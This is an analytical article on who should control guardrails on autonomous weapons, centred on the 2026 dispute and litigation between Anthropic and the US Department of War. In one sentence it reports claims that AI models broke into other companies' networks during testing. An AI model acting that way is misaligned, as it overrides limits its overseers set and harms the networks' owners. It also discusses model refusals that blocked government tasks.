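# Who should control the safety guardrails on autonomous weapons: AI companies, armed forces or lawmakers

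## What autonomous weapons are and what a guardrail on them can be

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can choose and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly for use against radars, ships and incoming missiles. They have become a wider public concern because cheap drones now carry software that recognises objects in video, and because armed forces have begun to use general-purpose AI models from civilian companies to sort intelligence and plan operations. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, and the AI company Anthropic came into conflict over who should decide what such software may do.

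In this debate, a guardrail is any rule or mechanism that limits what an AI system may do or what people may use it for. Examples include a contract clause, a switch inside a missile, an order to troops and a statute. People who argue about guardrails often have different weapons and software in mind.

### From detection to attack

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in a strike the kill chain. A sensor, such as a camera, a radar or a receiver for enemy signals, picks up an object. A person or a program classifies it, for example as a tank or an ambulance, and follows it as it moves. The next step is selection, which means choosing this object, out of everything in view, as the one to attack. Someone authorises the strike. The weapon fires or dives, an operator or a guidance system steers it in, and afterwards a drone or a patrol checks what it hit.

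Software can take over any of these steps, and much of the pressure to automate them comes from jamming. Most drones depend on an unbroken radio link to a pilot. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, most of them fall or drift off course when electronic warfare cuts that link. Operating a single small attack drone also takes three to six people. Manufacturers have responded with what they call "last mile" autonomy. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026), a survey of military AI systems, cites a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that continues the attack after communication fails. Whether such a module makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person had already picked the target when the link went down, which the marketing tends to omit.

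That detail is decisive because US policy distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target. Under DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, time its shot and home in unaided, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator chooses what it attacks.

### Types of weapon, and software that only advises

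A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. One example is the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small drone that circles until it has a target and then flies into it. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but a human flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

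An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emissions and destroys their source without anyone having to specify the particular radar. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described after it appeared in February 2025, reportedly uses onboard AI to select and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS says no country has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, by which it means a machine that receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method. DoD's standard for autonomy is much lower, and the Harpy meets it.

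Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select and attack targets on their own while a human watches and can stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun on US warships, for example, detects an incoming missile by radar and opens fire on criteria the crew has set beforehand, because nobody could approve each shot in time. Writers outside the Pentagon often say that such weapons have a human "on the loop", and that weapons that are roughly semi-autonomous have a human "in the loop".

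The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than these definitions suggest. DoD counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. In a case described by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, the commander's original choice barely determines what it attacks. DoD's text leaves open whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous.

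A weapon may also be able to do more on its own than its owner allows. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising. Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, so an arguably autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one, though a change of orders could let it operate autonomously.

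Diplomats have tried to close that gap by looking at capability alone. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines these weapons. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. On that reading, an Altius that can complete a mission alone is an autonomous weapon even if its users never allow it to. DoD's semi-autonomous category, by contrast, covers weapons *intended* to attack only what an operator has selected.

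Decision-support systems sift data and propose or rank targets for people, who then decide whether to strike. They differ from all the systems above because they do not carry out attacks themselves. Wood and colleagues describe two that the Israeli military uses. Lavender combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator approves every strike.

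Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it excludes most decision-support software. CSIS thinks this is a mistake and wants the definition to include any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them, whether in a munition or a command post. The argument is strong for software that will one day send its choices directly to a drone, but weaker for systems whose output still goes to a person. Even then, Wood and colleagues warn that people are prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without much scrutiny. An operator who approves every proposal in a few seconds exercises very little control, despite meeting the definition of human control.

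### Narrow targeting software and general-purpose models

The software that guides a drone onto a tank does one job and has little in common with a chatbot. Engineers train an image-recognition network on a large set of labelled pictures. In flight, the network marks regions of each video frame with a label and a confidence score. When the score for "tank" passes a threshold, a tracking program locks onto that region and the guidance system steers the drone towards it. This software can all run on a small computer inside the weapon.

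The algorithm in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, made by Hanwha Aerospace, was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the crew of whatever it hits. The comparison is a little unfair, since 800,000 well-chosen pictures are far more varied than ten hours of continuous footage. Still, the network can recognise only the kinds of thing its pictures showed. Older weapons such as the Harpy don't use image recognition.

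A general-purpose language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is trained on a very large amount of text, and often on images. The same model can draft a letter, write code or summarise intercepted messages. It usually runs in a data centre, and armed forces use it mostly for decision support. Wood and colleagues mention briefings and draft reports, and the data company Palantir sells an intelligence platform, MetaConstellation, that users can question in plain English. Language models also make different errors from image recognisers, which may label a bus as an armoured vehicle. A fluent summary from a language model may contain an invented detail that an analyst then passes on.

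Different companies make the two kinds of software. Weapons makers such as Anduril, AeroVironment and Hanwha build munitions and supply the targeting software with them. AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build general models and sell access to them, and Palantir connects models to military data. A laboratory's ban on using its model in autonomous weapons therefore does not restrict the Harpy or the Cheongeom, which do not use that model.

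Language models and autonomous weapons may yet be combined in the software that commands many weapons at once. CSIS expects this software eventually to carry decisions along the whole kill chain. Scale AI, a company that works with the US military, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall in DoD's categories. If a language model ever selects targets without supervision, it will more likely do so from this command software than from inside a missile.

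### Where a guardrail can sit

A limit on an autonomous weapon can sit in six places, and they differ most in who can take it away.

| Layer | Who holds it | What it can stop | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier and the buyer | Uses that the contract forbids, if the supplier learns of them and acts | Both by renegotiating; the buyer alone by changing supplier |
| The model's training | The company that trains the model | Requests that the model has learned to refuse | The company, or anyone who has a copy of the model and the skill to retrain it |
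| Hosting and monitoring | Whoever runs the computers | Requests that a filter catches; all use, by cutting off access | The host; the buyer, if it can move the model to its own computers |
| The weapon's hardware limits | The weapon's maker and the force that orders it | Attacks outside a fixed area or period; firing before an operator arms the weapon | The maker or the force, by refitting or reprogramming |
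| Military policy and rules of engagement | The defence ministry and commanders | Development, fielding or use by the force's own people | The same ministry and commanders |
| Law | Legislatures, and states that join a treaty | Conduct by companies or armed forces that the law forbids, mainly through courts, budgets and the threat of punishment | The legislature by amendment; a state by leaving the treaty |

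Supplier limits are the guardrails that the maker of the AI can set by itself or negotiate, through contracts, training and hosting. A contract clause gives the supplier grounds to object or withdraw, but it does not physically prevent anything. Training affects how the model responds to each request, but the model has no information beyond the request itself. An instruction to mark every truck in a photograph could serve a traffic survey or an air strike. Monitoring can reveal the pattern behind many such requests if the supplier runs the computers that host the model or receives the usage records, but on a classified military network it may do neither.

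Limits built into the weapon do not depend on anyone's good faith at the moment of attack. DoD requires designs that complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. It also wants protection against tampering and clear procedures for switching functions off. It requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct faults. Quick reprogramming makes a weapon safer if its owner is careful, but it also lets the owner loosen a software limit about as easily as tighten it.

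Military policy reaches further than any supplier's terms because it applies to every weapon a force buys, whoever made it. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and against whom they may use force, can narrow the use of a weapon for a single operation. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons but requires that their design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, legal review and, for many of these weapons, senior approval. "Appropriate" has no agreed definition, and the US delegation to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the setting. The people who write such a policy can also change it, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered DoD to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

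Law can bind both the supplier and the armed force, and neither can cancel it alone. It is also the slowest guardrail to create. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Armed forces that use these weapons still have to obey the general rules of war.

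### What the law of armed conflict already requires

Three duties in the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, matter most here. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of all three duties as binding.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. They must also spare fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the duty of precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong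 one.

These duties fall on states and people, so whoever launches an autonomous weapon has to meet them in advance, for every target it might find. This is harder because a target's legal status can change over time. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus could be a lawful target while it carries the soldiers, but a weapon that strikes it afterwards hits civilians, even if its software identified the bus perfectly. A tank or a warship is military by nature and poses much less of this risk, so the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to striking such objects.

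People are the hardest targets to classify under the law, because a surrendering soldier may look much like one who is still fighting. Proportionality is a different problem, because the military value of destroying a truck depends on the rest of the battle, which a drone's camera cannot show. A commander has to estimate that value and the likely civilian harm before sending out an autonomous weapon. This is feasible for a small area over ten minutes but close to guesswork for a whole district over a day.

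Collateral damage is unintended death, injury or destruction among civilians and civilian property. The law allows some of it, within the limits of proportionality and precautions. Friendly fire is an attack that hits the attacker's own or allied forces. The three duties are meant mainly to protect the other side's civilians and do little to protect an army's own soldiers from its mistakes, so friendly fire is largely a matter for military policy and weapon design. DoD addresses both through the term "unintended engagement", which covers force against anyone commanders did not mean to attack, as well as collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. DoD aims to reduce such events to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and this standard lets DoD decide what is acceptable.

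Humans with good information make these mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, so he authorised them to fire. The fire went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds might have caught the contradiction, but he would not let it make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but rejects them for close combat on the ground, where enemies hide among civilians. His error shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong, which is a danger for any system, human or automated, that treats agreement among its inputs as proof. It does not show that a machine would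 have done worse.

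## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

The US military was already relying on Anthropic's models when the company and DoD came into dispute over the limits on their use. DoD began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026).

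Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. DoD could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later court opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny. The first phrase is less precise than the categories in Directive 3000.09. It could cover every weapon that selects its own targets, or only weapons that nobody supervises.

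### From the contract to the designation

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic later gave the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, DoD's under secretary for research and engineering, cited the episode in a memorandum, writing that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad and that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Michael's complaint was about the executive's question, not about any interruption of the operation, but a commander who depends on the software has reason to worry that a company asking such questions might later interrupt one.

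In the same month, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language lets the government use the AI for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. It conflicted with Anthropic's first prohibition because US law does not ban autonomous weapons and the department's policy permits them under certain conditions.

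DoD spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not "want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's prohibition would have blocked little that DoD intended to do soon, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide. But Parnell's wording did not cover every autonomous weapon. When a soldier launches a weapon into an area to find its own targets, a human is involved, but the weapon is still autonomous by DoD's definition.

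On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing among other things that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The next day President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth publicly told DoD to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI, a rival, rushed to make its own deal with DoD. Within hours, the United States was at war with Iran.

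A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a product endangers national security systems, and it bars the product from those systems. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March DoD's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September. DoD said that month that it had stopped using the products and had removed them from Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps military staff analyse intelligence and manage targets.

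DoD required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction in court, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The contradiction weakens the claim that the danger was urgent but does not refute it, because removing software in the middle of a war has its own dangers.

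### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, both on 9 March. It went to a federal trial court in California to challenge the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. Hegseth had made the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company that receives notice of exclusion under this Act has 60 days to petition the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Only that court may review the decision.

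| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | That of "any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California, with appeal to the Ninth Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | The judge blocked the designation on 26 March | The court left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | The judge set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |
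| Position in late November 2026 | Not in force; the government had said it would appeal | In force; Anthropic had asked for a rehearing |

The first row explains much of the split, because an American company that negotiates openly over a contract is hard to describe as an adversary but much easier to describe as a person. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition.

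The California case also covered more of the government's conduct. In her March order (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*), Judge Rita Lin considered the designation and two other measures. Trump's ban applied to every agency, so the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website. Hegseth had also announced that anyone doing business with the military must cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which would have excluded from military work a defence contractor that used Claude for its customer service chatbot.

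In court, government lawyers defended a much narrower restriction than Hegseth had announced. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists their assurances that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to DoD, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop them from using it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. This narrower scope made the designation easier to defend as a security measure, though it was also harder to reconcile with what Hegseth had told the public.

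Lin blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. DoD had recorded the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation, and Lin called this classic retaliation against speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The government appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to Anthropic's brief in the other case (Anthropic, 2026).

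Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, without a trial. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim". She ruled for Anthropic on every claim except the claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority, and called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court.

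Lin's order permanently blocked the punitive measures but left the military free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as central to the ruling. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful uses. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit gave that uncertainty a great deal of weight.

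### The appeals court's reasoning

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm and expedited the case.

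Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The opinion began with what Claude could do in war: classify an object as a military target, determine that the criteria for attack were met and launch the strike. Claude would be part of an autonomous weapon system if it were connected to a weapon in that way. The judges said the technology's power and potential for misuse were obvious.

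The case depended on how Congress had defined "supply chain risk" in the 2018 Act. Under that definition, someone must be able to sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. That interference must also be a way to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use. Anthropic argued that the definition was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority gave the disputed words their ordinary dictionary meanings. According to CCIA, it took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

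Those definitions left Anthropic with few arguments. It admits that it trains Claude with restrictions that block tasks it does not want the model to perform. It has, for example, blocked Claude from making biological and chemical weapons, and it trains the model to follow a written constitution of values. In the court's terms, this training is skilful control over the product's design, and Claude denies the user a function when it refuses a task. The judges found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. They also relied on the dispute over the operation abroad, which in their view left DoD unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

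The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but it held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This reading has a practical argument in its favour, because a unit whose software does not carry out an order during an operation is in the same trouble whether the cause is a foreign spy or an ethical principle. But the court was interpreting a statute, and similar effects do not prove that Congress meant to treat a spy and a cautious supplier alike.

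Anthropic's best factual argument was its statement to the court that it cannot manipulate Claude after deployment on the Pentagon's classified networks (AP, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). The company said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour again in each new version, and that DoD "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

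The reply is partly right. General-purpose models improve so quickly that a military that froze its copy would soon be using an outdated one, so whoever controls the updates has continuing influence. But this control differs from a kill switch, because DoD can test a new version before installing it and keep running the old one in the meantime. A restriction added in retraining might leave DoD choosing between an outdated model and a restricted one, but it would not make a working system fail during a mission. The opinion therefore supports a fear of long-term dependence better than it supports Michael's fear that the software would suddenly stop.

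The Act also requires the head of an agency to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. One alternative would have been to restrict Claude only in systems where a refusal could be dangerous. The majority thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead, because examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. Any agency could use that reasoning to justify a blanket ban, since it is nearly always quicker than a selective one.

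Anthropic's remaining claims concerned procedure and speech. The Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation, and DoD skipped this step by claiming urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless because DoD had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had answered, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. On speech, the judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that DoD had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

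The two courts differ on this last point, and the wording of the statutes cannot explain why. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that DoD had reacted to a refusal. The refusal and the publicity came so close together that their timing does little to show which one prompted the government's action. Lin had an internal record that contained complaints about the company's conduct in the press, and the D.C. Circuit could point to an ultimatum that concerned only the contract. The government may have had both motives. The D.C. Circuit's broad deference to the executive on national security also made it less likely to question the stated reason.

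### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent deals mostly with the word "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, so she inferred that it must refer to similar acts, ones that are subversive, intentional and deceptive. She found support in the Act's legislative history, the record of what members of Congress said and wrote while making the law. Anthropic had stated its restrictions in the contract and defended them openly. In her view, the Act was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

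The text partly supports each side. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it chose not to require malice for the others. Another item, extracting data, could be done for many reasons. But if "manipulate" covers all skilful control over a product, it includes everything else on the list, and Congress had no need to mention sabotage. Nearly every software company controls how its product works and enforces its licence terms. On the majority's reading, many ordinary suppliers would meet the definition, and their only protection would be that the agency must first judge exclusion necessary.

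Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with Henderson on how to interpret the statute. He criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Legislative history is weak evidence if the text is clear, but the judges split two to one over this text, which suggests that it is unclear.

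Henderson also argued that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security itself. That risk matters more for supplier limits than Anthropic's own loss of business. A company that can lose only a contract may still decide to keep a restriction. If refusing also cuts it off from other contractors' work for DoD, fewer companies will refuse, and those that want military customers may avoid writing such limits at all.

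### What the courts have not decided

Neither court ruled on whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was wise. Lin asked whether the government had punished the company unlawfully, and the D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth had stayed within his powers. The D.C. Circuit treated balancing the risks from new technology as part of the Secretary's responsibility, so it had no reason to decide whether he had done it well. It could uphold the designation without finding that Claude, or any other model, could select targets reliably.

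The litigation also did not produce a rule on who should control the guardrails. Neither court's ruling prevents a company from refusing to sell without limits, or DoD from refusing to buy on those terms. The rulings differ on what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only remove one penalty for insisting on its restrictions, without restoring them in military systems.

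The appeals are unfinished. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government planned to challenge Lin's August ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

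Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, DoD could still insist on "any lawful use" in every contract, but it could no longer use the 2018 Act against a supplier merely for openly enforcing its limits.

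## The case for limits set by the company that makes the AI

On 26 February 2026, the day before Hegseth's deadline, Dario Amodei explained why he refused the Pentagon's terms. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of target and the attack. Amodei did not oppose them in principle and thought they "may prove critical for our national defense". He also called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. But he objected that today's best models are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails these weapons need "don't exist today".

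The objection therefore rests on two conditions, reliability and guardrails. Engineers could meet the first by building better models, but the second needs institutions to settle who commands such weapons and who can stop them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with DoD on making the models more reliable and that DoD had not accepted. He repeated the point a day later in an interview, published as CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said the company was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons" and had proposed building prototypes in a sandbox, a closed test environment. By his account, DoD was interested only if it could do whatever it wanted from the start.

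He does not specify, in the statement or the interview, what error rate or test result would satisfy him. Reliability can be measured, so this omission weakens his argument by leaving the company to decide when its condition has been met.

### Categorical refusals and Google's change of mind

Many campaigners would reject fully autonomous weapons whatever the tests showed. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, holds that a machine should never decide to kill a person, and a lower error rate does not answer that objection. Its *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The campaigners and Amodei wanted the same thing in February 2026, but they would disagree about using a model that passed its trials.

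Some technology workers have wanted even stricter limits. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to label objects in drone footage. The software did not choose targets, and human analysts looked at its output. The employees still wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to promise never to build warfare technology. That June, Google announced it would let the contract lapse. It also published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

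Google dropped that pledge in February 2025, and its executives explained that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI had dropped its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all signed Pentagon contracts. Google's refusal had kept its own engineers out of Project Maven for some years, but the project continued with other suppliers and grew into the Maven Smart System, which for a time included Claude.

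Anthropic never promised anything as broad as Google's 2018 pledge. It had already agreed to serve the military and was defending two exceptions, only one of which concerned weapons.

### What the maker knows about its product

Amodei bases his case for company-set limits mainly on developers' knowledge of their own models. Developers train a language model on examples instead of programming its behaviour line by line, so even they cannot fully predict what it will do. He told CBS News that anyone who has worked with these models has seen this unpredictability, that nobody has solved it, and that Anthropic is "a good judge of what our models can do reliably".

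By ordering risk warnings from AI companies, DoD has accepted part of this argument, namely that the companies know things it does not. More than 400 pages of contract documents, which The Intercept sued to obtain, show that the four companies agreed in 2025 to provide "risk forecasting" about their own products. According to the documents, such companies can help DoD understand the dangers of coming models and avoid strategic surprise.

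However, whether a drone picks out the right truck depends on more than its AI model. It also depends on the camera, the weather and the enemy's decoys, and armed forces have far more experience with those than a software company does. The contracts allowed DoD to give the companies test data and briefings on military missions, presumably because the companies lacked them. So even if Anthropic is the best judge of how often Claude invents a detail, it may be a poor judge of how much that matters on a particular mission.

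Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the idea that AI companies should assess these risks. She told The Intercept that it creates a conflict of interest and lets companies decide life-and-death questions that belong to a democratic process. She wants independent assessment, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Her criticism is strongest when a company vouches for its product, but a company that calls its product unfit for a use a customer wants is usually speaking against its commercial interest. Khlaaf also accuses the laboratories of dwelling on risks that make them look important, such as an AI arms race, but a warning that a model would shoot the wrong people is unflattering to the company that made it.

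Even so, a warning is all that superior knowledge obviously justifies. To justify a ban, Amodei also needs the premise that a maker shares responsibility for foreseeable harm. He states this premise when he says that Anthropic will not "knowingly provide a product that puts America’s warfighters and civilians at risk". This is an ordinary product safety argument, and he mentions soldiers and civilians together because a weapon that misidentifies people is a defective product for both.

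### The comparison with Boeing

Jo Ling Kent, who interviewed Amodei for CBS, objected that Boeing builds aircraft for the military without telling it how to use them. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft because they have existed for a long time, whereas the computing power that goes into AI models doubles every four months. His argument is a reason for the military to take an AI company's advice, but less clearly a reason to let the company make the final decision.

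A better reply is that aircraft makers do set limits. *DisInfo 101*, a flyingpenguin blog post about the interview, notes that military aircraft come with technical restrictions. Amodei's position on reliability resembles such a restriction. *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, a study guide to another of his interviews, summarises it as a technical assessment that nobody built or tested the models to operate safely in fully autonomous weapons.

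The analogy shows that a maker can most easily defend limits based on what its product can safely do. A flight manual gives the speed beyond which the wings may fail, but does not cover which country to bomb. A warning that an AI model has not been tested for unsupervised targeting would belong in such a manual. Yet an air force that owns the aircraft can exceed the manual's limits in an emergency and accept the consequences, whereas Anthropic's contract would have forbidden the use altogether. Applied strictly, the analogy supports a prominent warning and perhaps a refusal to provide engineering support, but it does not by itself support a veto over a customer who has read the warning and wants to go ahead.

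### Where the law is silent

Amodei also argues that the law has not kept up with technology, and his case is much stronger for surveillance than for weapons. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The lack of a prohibition mattered less when nobody could sift so much data, but AI can now turn it into a profile of almost anyone.

Congress has never legislated specifically on autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government points out that Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, not a statute. She also quotes the January 2026 memorandum behind the "any lawful use" clause. The memorandum directs DoD to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as intended. This gives suppliers some reason to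 doubt that the policy will stay as strict as it is. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had written guidelines.

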